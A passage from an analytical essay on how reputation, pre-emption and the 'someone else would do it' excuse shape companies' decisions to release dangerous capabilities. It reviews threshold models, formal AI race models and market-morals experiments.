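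Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If only the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else's threshold is at least 2.

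The same thing can happen with companies. Suppose five companies would gain different amounts from releasing a dangerous capability, and the reputational penalty is 120 for the first to release it, then 95, 75, 60 and 50 for those that follow.

| Company | Gain from releasing | Releases so far | Penalty it faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 125 | 0 | 120 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 95 |
| C | 80 | 2 | 75 |
| D | 65 | 3 | 60 |
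| E | 55 | 4 | 50 |

Company A releases because its gain is larger than the penalty. Its release lowers the penalty to 95, so B releases too, and the process continues until all five have released. If B's gain were 90 instead of 100, B would not release. The penalty would remain at 95, which is too high for C, D and E, so A would be the only company to release. The average gain across the five companies would have fallen only from 85 to 83.

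For large groups, Granovetter writes the process as

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

Here r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(r) is the share whose threshold is r or lower. If 60% have joined, the share in the next period is the share with a threshold of 60% or less. The process stops when F(r) = r, because nobody still outside has a low enough threshold. The outcome depends on whether there are gaps between the thresholds, which an average doesn't show. Macy and Evtushenko, who later revisited the model, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in taking part to how that interest is distributed.

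This makes an industry's restraint hard to judge from its record. If only one company has released a capability, the managers of the others may be people who would never do so, or one more release may be enough to make the rest follow. In the five-company example, the arrival of a newcomer that would gain 97 is enough. The newcomer releases, the penalty falls to 75, and B and C follow, then D and E.

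The simple version of Granovetter's model assumes that nobody leaves after joining and that everyone who joins has the same influence. Companies, however, can withdraw a product, as Pioneer withdrew its plan, and some have far more influence than others. An unknown startup's release may hardly lower the penalty for a bank's main software supplier that releases later, while a release by the supplier's closest competitor could remove most of it.

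### When one company's scandal hurts the others

If people blame a whole category, they may also blame companies that have done nothing wrong. The management scholars King, Lenox and Barnett compare an industry's reputation to a common pasture, which all its users depend on and any one of them can damage. Zhang's thesis (2021), *Managing an Industrial Stigma Spillover*, cites an established body of research finding that a scandal also hurts innocent companies similar enough to the offender.

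Suppose one of five companies cuts corners on safety and gains 50, but causes a scandal that costs the industry 100. The careless company bears 40 of that and each of the others bears 15. The careless company still comes out 10 ahead, but the industry as a whole loses 50. The other four would together pay up to 60 to prevent this. They could set common standards, refuse to work with the offender or ask the government for rules that bind everyone. But each would prefer that the others did the work, and a company outside their association can ignore them. Discipline within an industry also does not always protect the public, as when the tobacco companies agreed not to break ranks.

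Shared blame also makes restraint less rewarding once a rival has released something. In the earlier example, a follower earns 60 and loses 20 in reputation. If 10 of that 20 is damage to the whole industry, a company suffers it even if it stays out and earns nothing. Staying out is then worth −10 instead of 0, while following is still worth 40.

Some companies respond to shared blame by leaving the business. Durand and Vergne (2015), in *Asset divestment as a response to media attacks in stigmatized industries*, found that arms companies were more likely to sell arms assets after media attacks on them or their peers. *Categorical Stigma and Firm Disengagement*, a study of American nuclear power between 1970 and 2000, also treats withdrawal as a possible response to public disapproval, alongside defensive measures and efforts to improve the company's image. So having more companies in a category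 doesn't always mean less blame for each. If every new scandal brings fresh attacks on all of them, total blame may grow faster than the number of companies.

### Pioneers that failed and pioneers that won admiration

A failed first release can make the next one harder. In 2016 Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter, and users soon got it to repeat racist statements. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, published in January 2023, cites such failures as a reason large technology companies became reluctant to release their most advanced AI. After Tay, other companies had a vivid example of what could go wrong and no established product to cite as an excuse.

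Meta had a similar experience in November 2022 with Galactica, an AI system it presented as a tool for scientific research. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days because scholars complained that the system produced unreliable information. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, and the technology industry embraced it although it also made things up. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary" and that other companies had matched it. He had an interest in saying so, but if he was roughly right, the difference in reception had less to do with the technology than with who released it and what they offered it for. Galactica's critics were the people it was meant to help, and they needed accurate information, while many of ChatGPT's users were trying out something new and had less reason to mind its mistakes.

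The same act can also bring blame from one group and praise from another. Ahmadjian and Robinson found that while the Japanese press was condemning job cuts, American investment banks were praising companies that announced them, and that companies with more foreign shareholders were more likely to cut jobs. A company that raises its money from people who admire a release may face no penalty for releasing first, however unpopular the release is elsewhere.

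A company that follows others can still be blamed for its own mistakes. Alphabet's shares fell over a factual error by its chatbot, Bard, more than two months after ChatGPT's release. By then investors had no reason to see releasing a chatbot as a breach of a norm, but they could still worry that Bard was worse than ChatGPT.

A first release leads to others mainly when the pioneer can keep its product on the market. It usually can if its customers and investors want the product and the harm falls on bystanders. Rivals then see that a company can survive the penalty, and they follow if the penalty they would still face is smaller than the profit they could still make. If the product hurts the people who use it, as Galactica's errors did, the pioneer is more likely to withdraw it, and rivals learn that the penalty is high. The harm also has to appear before rivals decide whether to follow.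 Google followed ChatGPT within weeks, so harm that took a year to appear would have come too late to affect its decision.

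## What changes when being first also pays

In the face-search example, an established company does better by waiting, because it loses 20 overall if it releases first, after a reputational penalty of 120, and earns 40 if it follows. Waiting becomes risky if the first company to release also takes business from the others.

Suppose the first company to release the tool still loses 20 overall. It now keeps the whole market for the tool, so followers earn nothing from it, and it also takes existing customers worth 60 from each rival. A company that waits loses nothing if its rivals wait too, but loses 60 if one of them releases first. If the probability of a rival releasing first is q, a company that waits loses 60q on average. This is more than the 20 it would lose by releasing when q is greater than one third, so releasing is then the better choice.

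| Chance that a rival moves first | Result of waiting | Result of releasing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −6 | −20 | Wait |
| 30% | −18 | −20 | Wait |
| 40% | −24 | −20 | Release |
| 80% | −48 | −20 | Release |

Economists call it pre-emption when a company releases early because a rival may otherwise release first. In this example, the company expects to lose money by releasing and would prefer that nobody released. But a rumour that raises q from 30% to 40% is enough to make it release, even though the reputational penalty is as large as before and no rival has acted yet.

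Such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If two companies each expect the other to wait, both wait and neither loses anything. If each sees more than a one-in-three chance that the other will release, both release, and each concludes that it was right to be suspicious. Having more rivals makes release more likely. If each rival has an independent 5% chance of releasing, eight rivals are enough to raise q, the chance that at least one releases, above one third.

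A larger penalty raises the threshold. If the penalty were 150 instead of 120, going first would cost the company 50 overall, and it would wait unless q exceeded five sixths. Above 160, it would wait even if it were certain to be beaten. Reputation can still prevent a release, but the penalty now has to exceed the gain from the tool plus the business the company would lose by waiting.

People act on beliefs about rivals that have not yet acted. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Ding notes that OpenAI has reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Such beliefs can be wrong. During the Second World War,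 American scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. The German armaments minister, Albert Speer, later wrote that Hitler had decided not to pursue one, partly for fear of an unstoppable chain reaction.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Most formal models of an AI race cover development rather than release, and describe how much safety companies give up to arrive first. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early one, in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster and 1 − e if a rival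 wins safely, where e measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, so the cut gains it εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens one time in n with n teams, so it costs ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

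s = μ / (e × n).

If μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts, but a shortcut improves its chances of winning as much as before.

More information also increases the danger in this model. If every team knows every team's capability, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. A leader that knows it is far ahead can take precautions without losing its lead, but one that knows the runner-up is close gives up almost all its precautions to stay in front.

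*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines how the length of the race affects developers' behaviour. Simulated developers compete in pairs over many rounds, and each works safely throughout, works unsafely throughout, or starts safely and then copies its opponent's last move. Unsafe work is faster and saves the cost of precautions, but it risks a setback that wipes out the developer's earnings. The faster developer gets a small benefit each round, and the end of the race brings a large prize. Over time, developers imitate the strategies that earn most.

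In a short race the prize matters far more than the earnings from each round. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, developers as a group do better by working safely when the risk of a setback is above 33%, but imitation leads them to work safely only when the risk is above 78%. If unsafe work is s times as fast, these thresholds are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). Han and colleagues call the range between them the "dilemma zone". In a long race the earnings from each round matter more, and safe strategies usually win. Similarly, sellers in Klein and Leffler's model keep their promises as long as enough of their profit lies in the future.

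### Whether more rivals make it worse

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra teams usually increase the danger. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found the opposite for any number of rivals above two. Each player in Polborn's model chooses how tightly to restrict a new technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and improve the player's chance of winning a prize. They may also set off a catastrophe that lowers every player's payoff by 1, and the chance of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses.

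A player with tighter restrictions than the loosest player's is therefore reducing its chances of winning without making anyone safer. It does better by loosening them, so all players end up with equally loose restrictions, even those who care little about winning. The most reckless player, the one who values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe, determines how much restraint the whole group can sustain.

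Competition to be first can be dangerous even when the prize is small. Suppose two rivals each value winning a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe, and the risk rises in proportion to looseness. If a player that is 10% looser than its rival wins 57% of the time, the chance of catastrophe is about 7% at best. If the same margin wins 95% of the time, the chance is about 42%. With more rivals, a small loosening is less likely to beat all of them, while a catastrophe remains nearly as bad for each player. Polborn concludes that two rivals are the worst case, provided nobody values winning more than avoiding catastrophe.

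Polborn later worked with two University of Chicago economists on a model in which more competitors do increase the risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build AGI, an AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, to improve its chance of being first, and safety, to reduce the risk of doom. When more firms share the industry's resources, more of those resources go to speed. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

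The two results differ because a new competitor in Polborn's own model adds to the risk only if it is less strict than everyone else, whereas in the joint model its arrival shifts the whole industry's resources towards speed.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) comes closest to modeling the decision about when to release. Two companies each improve an AI system and choose a release date. Waiting raises quality but delays revenue, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market, 70% in the main example. A company without a rival would release at time 2.40, in the paper's own units. With a rival, each company wants to release just before the other, so the first release moves earlier until releasing first with a poor product is worth no more than releasing later with a good one. That happens at time 0.38, when quality is 32% of its maximum, compared with 91% at time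 2.40.

Qi has both companies release at 0.38, and cites November 2025, when xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released new models in less than two weeks. But the payoffs in the model don't support a cluster of releases. Sharing the market at 0.38 is worth about 0.15 to each company, while following at 2.40 is worth about 0.21, so once one company has released, the other does better by waiting. The model better explains why the first release comes too early. With more than two companies, it comes even earlier, because the followers must split the remaining 30%.

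*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate how much of a race's speed comes from the reward for being first. In its model, three laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule designed to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months.

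The laboratories in Gan's model have two reasons to go faster than the common rule. They compete for a prize, and each bears only part of the risk it creates. If racing carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, removing the prize first closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes less of the gap, and the average over the two orders is 65%. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, that average is 44%.

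### Where reputation would enter

None of these models includes a first-release penalty, though some include something close to reputation.

| Model | Closest thing to reputation | Where a reputational penalty would enter |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | None | As a cost of low safety, even without a disaster |
| Han and colleagues | A chance of being found out, which costs one round's earnings | As lower earnings in later rounds too |
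| Polborn | None, since loosening restrictions costs nothing directly | As a direct cost of loosening them |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A catastrophe that hurts every firm, whoever caused it | As a loss for the firm at fault alone |
| Qi | A better reputation for whoever releases first, and concern for reputation as a support for voluntary delay | As a deduction from the first company's payoff |
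| Gan | None, since revenue from customers does not affect the final payoff | As customers lost by a laboratory that takes more risk |

Being found out hardly matters in Han and colleagues' short race. In a typical case, the prize is 10,000 and an unsafe developer earns at most 4 in each of about 67 rounds, so a developer caught in every round would lose less than 300. It could lose much more if customers left for good, especially if their business were worth more than the prize.

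Adding a penalty to Armstrong and colleagues' model gives an idea of what it could do. Suppose a team that takes no precautions loses a quarter of the value of winning, and a team that takes some precautions loses proportionally less. With two teams and μ and e both at 1, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the chance of disaster falls from 50% to 25%.

In Qi's model, the first company to release gets a payoff of at most about 0.5. Deducting a penalty of 0.2 from that company's payoff would delay the first release from time 0.38 to about 1.08. If the penalty were above about 0.29, each company would wait for the other to release first and take the blame.

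Both calculations assume that the penalty stays the same whatever rivals do. In Polborn's model, all players end with equally loose restrictions, so a customer comparing them would have no reason to punish one over another. A penalty for being worse than the competition would therefore disappear once every company had become reckless. A penalty for looseness itself would remain, and Polborn notes that if loosening carried a large enough direct penalty, competition would no longer drive players to abandon all restraint, and those who cared much less about winning could keep tighter restrictions than the rest.

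*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) includes reputational losses, but they fall on companies that build services on another firm's language model. For example, an airline's chatbot might embarrass the airline by giving unqualified legal advice. The model's provider loses no reputation directly, and the airline may pay the provider for extra safety training.

### When companies can watch each other

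If the risk is high enough, each competitor may prefer to stop, provided the others do too. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused. He answered, "I think so." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this problem with two companies that keep advancing until they decide to stop for good. The further the leader goes, the greater the chance of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Each company suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both companies race until the disaster happens, even if both would have stopped. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects.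 Only high trust makes endless racing between two reasonable companies very unlikely.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes a model in which companies can pause and start again. Knowledge about safety improves at a steady rate, and the danger depends on how far the leading company has gone beyond it. The companies race if the danger is low, but if it is high, they advance only as fast as safety knowledge does, without any government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible. Because each company can see and respond to the other's moves, the threat of a future race can discourage a company from breaking away. The threat is less effective if companies can hide new capabilities until release, because one of them can then build a lead before the other responds.

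Transparency helps here but increases danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where teams choose their level of safety once and cannot react later. In that model, knowing that a rival is close only encourages teams to cut safety further. Even when companies can react, faster information can delay stopping, because a company that will quickly learn of its rival's decision may wait for the rival to stop first.

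### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race similar to Han and colleagues' model. Participants played online in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, or each won half if they tied.

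A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose with how often the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% in the three versions of the experiment. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and to test whether people more willing to take risks chose Unsafe more often. They added the 10% group later. They found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups and no significant effect of risk preferences. Many participants chose Unsafe even in the 90% group, where a winner who always did so had a 90% chance of losing everything.

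The main findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest is that participants responded to their opponent's last move. If a participant had just played Safe and was level in the race, their odds of choosing Unsafe next nearly doubled when the opponent had just played Unsafe.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so participants who were behind took more risks. But this estimate barely reached statistical significance in one version of the analysis and did not reach it in another. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. These estimates are associations between successive moves, so they don't prove that one move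 caused the next.

Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would have acted without one. It also included no customers, employees or public who could punish an unsafe choice, and Fernández Domingos and Han list reputational concerns among the features of real races that it leaves out. It is therefore evidence of how people respond to competitive pressure without reputation to restrain them.

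### Warnings that rivals discount

A company that finds a serious danger could warn its rivals, hoping that everyone will slow down. But it would also benefit if only the rivals slowed down, so they have reason to doubt the warning. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem. In its model, two competing laboratories each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

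Suppose a rival initially sees a 20% chance that a danger is real. If the other laboratory warned only of real dangers, a warning would remove all doubt. If it also gave a false warning a quarter of the time when there was no danger, the rival should put the chance after a warning at

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 50%.

A rival that would slow down only if it were at least 60% sure would then ignore even an honest warning.

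The paper finds that laboratories can get stuck requiring too much evidence before they act. Neither wants to act on moderate evidence and lose its place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to make them act together. Selectively disclosing evidence to make a danger look worse can also backfire, because it makes rivals distrust shared evidence in general. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify it independently. A close competitor is more likely to be in that position, but it may also gain the most if the company giving the warning slows down.

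According to Ding, Sam Altman voiced such suspicion when he called Anthropic's presentation of Claude Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". Better evidence would overcome this doubt, but in Ding's model even a rival that fully believes a warning may speed up.

A limited disaster might convince companies that the danger is greater than they thought. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that if the winner still takes nearly everything, even such a disaster will not decisively change the race unless it also changes what companies stand to gain or lose.

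### How much being first is worth

The race models assume a reward for being first rather than measuring it. The 70% market share in Qi's main example is an assumption, and Gan adjusted the strength of the contest until the laboratories raced at a speed chosen in advance. A company has less reason to release before its rivals if it could recover most of what it would lose by coming second.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose that a beaten company can win back an amount R by releasing its own version. The chance of being beaten then has to exceed

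20 / (60 − R)

before releasing first is the better choice. If R is 20, the threshold rises from one third to one half. If a follower can still make 40 from the tool, as in the original example, waiting is never worse than going first.

Technical leads in AI have sometimes been short. Qi notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 model with its own R1 in January 2025, and that Google's Gemini 3 overtook ChatGPT on major benchmarks later that year. Google caught up technically even though it had been slow to release a chatbot. But a company that leads on benchmarks may not win back the customers it lost, because users get used to a product and businesses build their own software around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

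Gan's results suggest that shorter leads would slow a race. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Actual open releases come later and leave out some research, so they would slow the race less.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the winner's. They mainly discuss countries, but their reasoning also applies to companies. They say supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In the paper's example, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

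Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that racing alone is worth as much as 4. The first country to build AGI might not be able to dominate the others, and the rush would increase the risk of losing control of the technology or provoking a war. If racing alone is worth less than the 3 that each side gets when neither races, racing is the better choice only if the other side is likely enough to race. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* also disputes the comparison to that game, and invites readers to try their own estimates of the chance of doom.

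This weakens the case for racing, but countries may still race out of suspicion. If racing alone is worth 2.5 instead of 4, a country does better by racing if it thinks the other is more than 20% likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they argue that such certainty is implausible and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, while cooperation makes it less likely.

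Economists disagree about how far one company's restraint would slow the others. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down if a company can convincingly commit to putting more resources into safety. In Gan's model, when a single laboratory adopts the cautious pace, its rivals slow only partway to it, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit that a rule for everyone would bring.

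## Experiments on the excuse that someone else would do it

Managers who expect a rival to release a dangerous capability may lose their moral objections to releasing it, as well as their financial reason to wait. They can tell themselves, "if I don't do it, someone else will", which economists call the replacement excuse. Employees and customers who accept the excuse have less reason to punish the company, which can weaken reputation as a restraint.

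### The argument and its premises

For a company that has built a dangerous capability, the argument goes like this:

1. If we hold back, a competitor will release the same capability and cause the same harm.
2. Holding back would therefore protect nobody.
3. It is acceptable to profit from a harm that we cannot prevent.
4. We may therefore release the capability and take the profit.

What competitors would do and how much harm would follow are factual questions, but whether a company may profit from a harm it cannot prevent is a moral question that evidence about competitors can't settle.

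The factual claim that someone else would do it is often only partly true. A company that sees an 80% chance of a rival releasing the same thing would still prevent a fifth of the expected harm by holding back. If the rival needed another six months, holding back would prevent six months of harm and give potential victims time to prepare. A company's release may also prompt its rivals to release, as in the five-company example, where B, C, D and E all wait until A has released. Economists call people or companies pivotal if their choice can change the outcome, so the claim is fully true only for a company that is not pivotal at all.

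Many people reject the excuse even when someone else would certainly have done it. Few would acquit a hired killer because the client had a second killer ready. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences has more trouble explaining what the first killer did wrong, since the victim would have died either way.

Governments use the excuse too. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, 2024) gives the example of British arms sales. Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 argued that if Britain shut down its defence industry, someone else would supply the weapons.

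### Mice, leprosy and repeated decisions

The best-known experiment on markets and morals is *Morals and Markets* (2013), by the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech. Participants could take money or save a mouse that was left over from animal research and would otherwise die. Of those who decided alone, 45.9% took 10 euros and let the mouse die. Others bargained over how to split 20 euros, and a mouse died whenever a buyer and a seller agreed. In a market with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76% of sellers accepted 10 euros or less, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

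In *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), a University of Bonn summary, Falk called the logic of the replacement excuse "a general characteristic of markets". But the excuse can't explain most of the increase. Falk and Szech also ran a market with only one buyer and one seller, where either could save the mouse by refusing, and 72.2% of sellers still accepted 10 euros or less. The larger market had two more sellers than buyers, so a seller could claim that someone else would sell, but each buyer who refused lowered the maximum number of deaths by one.

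*Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir, 2020) identifies another difference between the two settings. Participants who decided alone made one decision, while those in the market traded for ten rounds. Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any round, so a seller who refused to trade in nine rounds and sold in one counted as willing to let a mouse die.

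Bartling and colleagues ran an experiment with 666 students in Zurich to separate the effect of the market from that of repetition. If a pair split 20 Swiss francs, the researchers did not donate the 60 francs that would have paid for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. Some participants bargained in a market, and others decided alone how much they would need to be paid to give up the donation. Within each group, some decided once and others ten times.

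| Setting | Accepted 10 francs or less, one round | Accepted 10 francs or less at least once in ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one decision made alone with ten rounds in a market reproduces Falk and Szech's result almost exactly. When the number of rounds is equal, the remaining differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Participants also didn't become steadily more selfish over the ten rounds. Most of those who decided alone changed their price at least once, so more rounds gave them more chances to lapse.

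Ziegler and colleagues later repeated both kinds of decision the same number of times and did find a difference. Over four rounds, 59% of people deciding alone cancelled a charitable donation at least once in exchange for no more money than the donation was worth, compared with 89% of people in a market where each could trade one unit. They had not planned this comparison. So researchers still disagree about whether markets weaken morals when each trader can prevent harm by refusing. Neither result is much evidence about the replacement excuse, because testing it requires a market where refusing doesn't prevent the harm.

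### A market of replaceable traders

Ziegler and colleagues built such a market. Five buyers and five sellers traded anonymously, and each trade cancelled a donation to UNICEF of about 1.50 euros, enough for four doses of measles vaccine. The buyer and seller shared a gain from each trade, which started at 3.80 euros and then fell to 2.40, 0.60, 0.40 and finally 0.20. Only the first two gains were larger than the donation cancelled.

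The researchers ran three versions of the market, with 100 participants in each. In the first, each trader could trade one unit, so a trader who refused reduced the maximum number of trades from five to four. In the second, each could trade up to three units, and a refusal reduced the maximum from 15 to 12. In the third, each could trade up to all 15 units. One willing buyer and one willing seller could then cancel every donation, so nobody else could save any by refusing.

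| Most units one person could trade | Effect of one person refusing | Share of possible trades made | Participants who tried to make the least profitable trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | At least one donation saved | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 of 15 | At least three donations saved | 78.3% | 32% |
| 15 of 15 | None, if others keep trading | 99% | 83% |

The least profitable trades gave each side about 10 cents if they split the gain evenly. When the same participants decided alone, only 9% would cancel a donation for 20 cents, about twice as much. Behaviour changed when traders could no longer prevent any donation from being cancelled. Trading more units did not cause the change by itself, since behaviour in the three-unit market was much like that in the one-unit market.

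Participants also rated how socially appropriate it was to cancel a donation of 1.50 euros in exchange for 1 euro. They earned a bonus if their answer matched the most common one in their session, which gave them a reason to report the shared view rather than defend their own conduct. They rated the act as slightly less inappropriate in a market than when someone decided alone. But ratings hardly differed between the three markets. On average, people still considered such trades inappropriate after taking part in a market where almost everyone made them, and one participant wrote that the selfishness in one market had "almost made me cry".

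People still held the norm but stopped following it. In an industry, a poll of managers could therefore find broad agreement that a release would be wrong even when nearly all of them are about to approve one.

### The excuse or the least moral trader

The 15-unit market could have produced the same total without anyone using the excuse. If one buyer and one seller didn't care about vaccines, they could make every trade while the other eight refused. Ziegler and colleagues call this market selection. It resembles an industry in which one company that doesn't fear for its reputation releases what all the others have held back.

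Before the market opened, each participant stated how much money they would need to cancel a donation. If a few indifferent people were responsible, those who had asked for the most money should have stayed out of the least profitable trades. But 72% of the half who asked for more tried to make these trades, compared with 94% of the half who asked for less.

Ziegler and colleagues then ran new markets in which they grouped participants by how much they cared about the donations. Some groups contained only people from the middle half of the range, and the researchers told them so. Market selection should have had much less effect in these groups, because nobody in them was indifferent enough to dominate trading. They still made 99.8% of the possible trades, compared with 100% in groups made up of people from the two extremes.

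Another pair of experiments changed how many others participants expected to try to trade. Before the thirteenth trade, some saw figures from an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 people had tried to make that trade. Others saw figures from a session in which nobody had. Both sets of figures were real, but the second came from the three-unit market. Participants who saw the high figure expected about seven others to try, while those who saw the low one expected fewer than four. Of those who moved first, 70% tried to trade after seeing the high figure and 44% after seeing the low one.

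This shows that expecting others to trade makes people more willing to trade, but it doesn't fully prove that they reasoned "I will be replaced". They may have copied the others or taken their behaviour as permission. Ziegler and colleagues asked participants directly how likely it was that the next trade depended on them. The answers were unrelated to how many others they expected to trade, and did not predict their own trading as those expectations did. The researchers suspect the question was too hard to answer while trading.

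Newer evidence suggests that market selection matters more in some settings than the excuse that someone else would do it. *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence* (Holzmann, 2026) compared a market with one consumer to a market shared by two, where each purchase caused carbon emissions. Emissions were higher in the shared market, but the pattern fit better with one consumer buying what the other had declined than with consumers buying because they expected the other to do so anyway.

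When companies do act on this excuse, they can make it true. Suppose ten companies, none of them reckless, would all prefer that nobody released a face-search tool, but each is certain that the others will. All ten release it. Each was right that refusing alone would have changed nothing, but the harm would not have happened if all ten had refused.

Such a market may also mislead people about each other. After trading, participants in both the three-unit and the 15-unit market believed that their peers cared less about the donations than they really did. Participants also asked for about 20 cents less to cancel a donation when they decided alone again. A company that watches its rivals release one product after another could likewise conclude that the rivals' managers have no objections, when those managers are only using the excuse that someone else would do it.

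Ziegler and colleagues conclude that removing the worst offender may achieve little if others can take its place. They doubt, for example, that breaking up Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, would solve the American opioid crisis. They recommend limiting how much each trader can sell, because a trader who refuses to sell then reduces the total sold. Under a cap on the whole market, a trader who holds back can instead leave more of the quota for others.

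### When a norm limits the excuse

A clear norm may make people less willing to use the excuse. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) tested whether people act more selfishly when someone else could take the same profit if they declined. In a 2017 version with the same title, Bartling and Özdemir reported that people acted more selfishly when no norm applied, but not when a norm classed the selfish act as immoral. In the published version, they write more cautiously that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the excuse.

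Ziegler and colleagues found that the excuse influenced people despite a clear norm. A norm may be harder to follow in a fast market, where traders see others profit round after round.

The excuse may change the norm itself. In another experiment, Holzmann and the economist Alexander Danzer had participants choose between money for themselves and lower carbon emissions. When participants could assume that someone else would consume whatever they gave up, they chose the money more often and considered that choice more socially acceptable. The excuse that a product would otherwise go to waste had an even larger effect. A company that has already spent heavily on building a capability could use both excuses.

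People are also more likely to follow a norm when others can punish them for breaking it. Riehm, Fugger and colleagues (2021), in *Social Norms and Market Behavior*, ran online markets with about 300 buyers and 300 sellers each, in which every trade cancelled an 18-euro donation for vaccines. In the basic version, 39% of people chose to enter the market. In another version, every trader had an observer who could spend up to 3 euros of their own money to cut the trader's earnings by three times as much. Most observers were willing to pay to punish trading, and 33% of people entered the market, with most of the drop coming from sellers.

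The observers resemble customers who give up something to punish a company, except that they had not dealt with the traders themselves. Their willingness to pay shows that bystanders may want to punish harm to others, though in most real markets they have no way to do so.

Riehm and colleagues also measured something close to Granovetter's thresholds. In a third version, traders could make their entry depend on how many others stayed out. About half refused and 24% entered regardless of what others did, while 23% made their choice conditional. So many people refused outright that most conditional traders stayed out too, and only 25% entered. If all the conditional traders had expected a busy market, almost half of the participants would have entered, with no change in anyone's values.

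### Competition outside the laboratory

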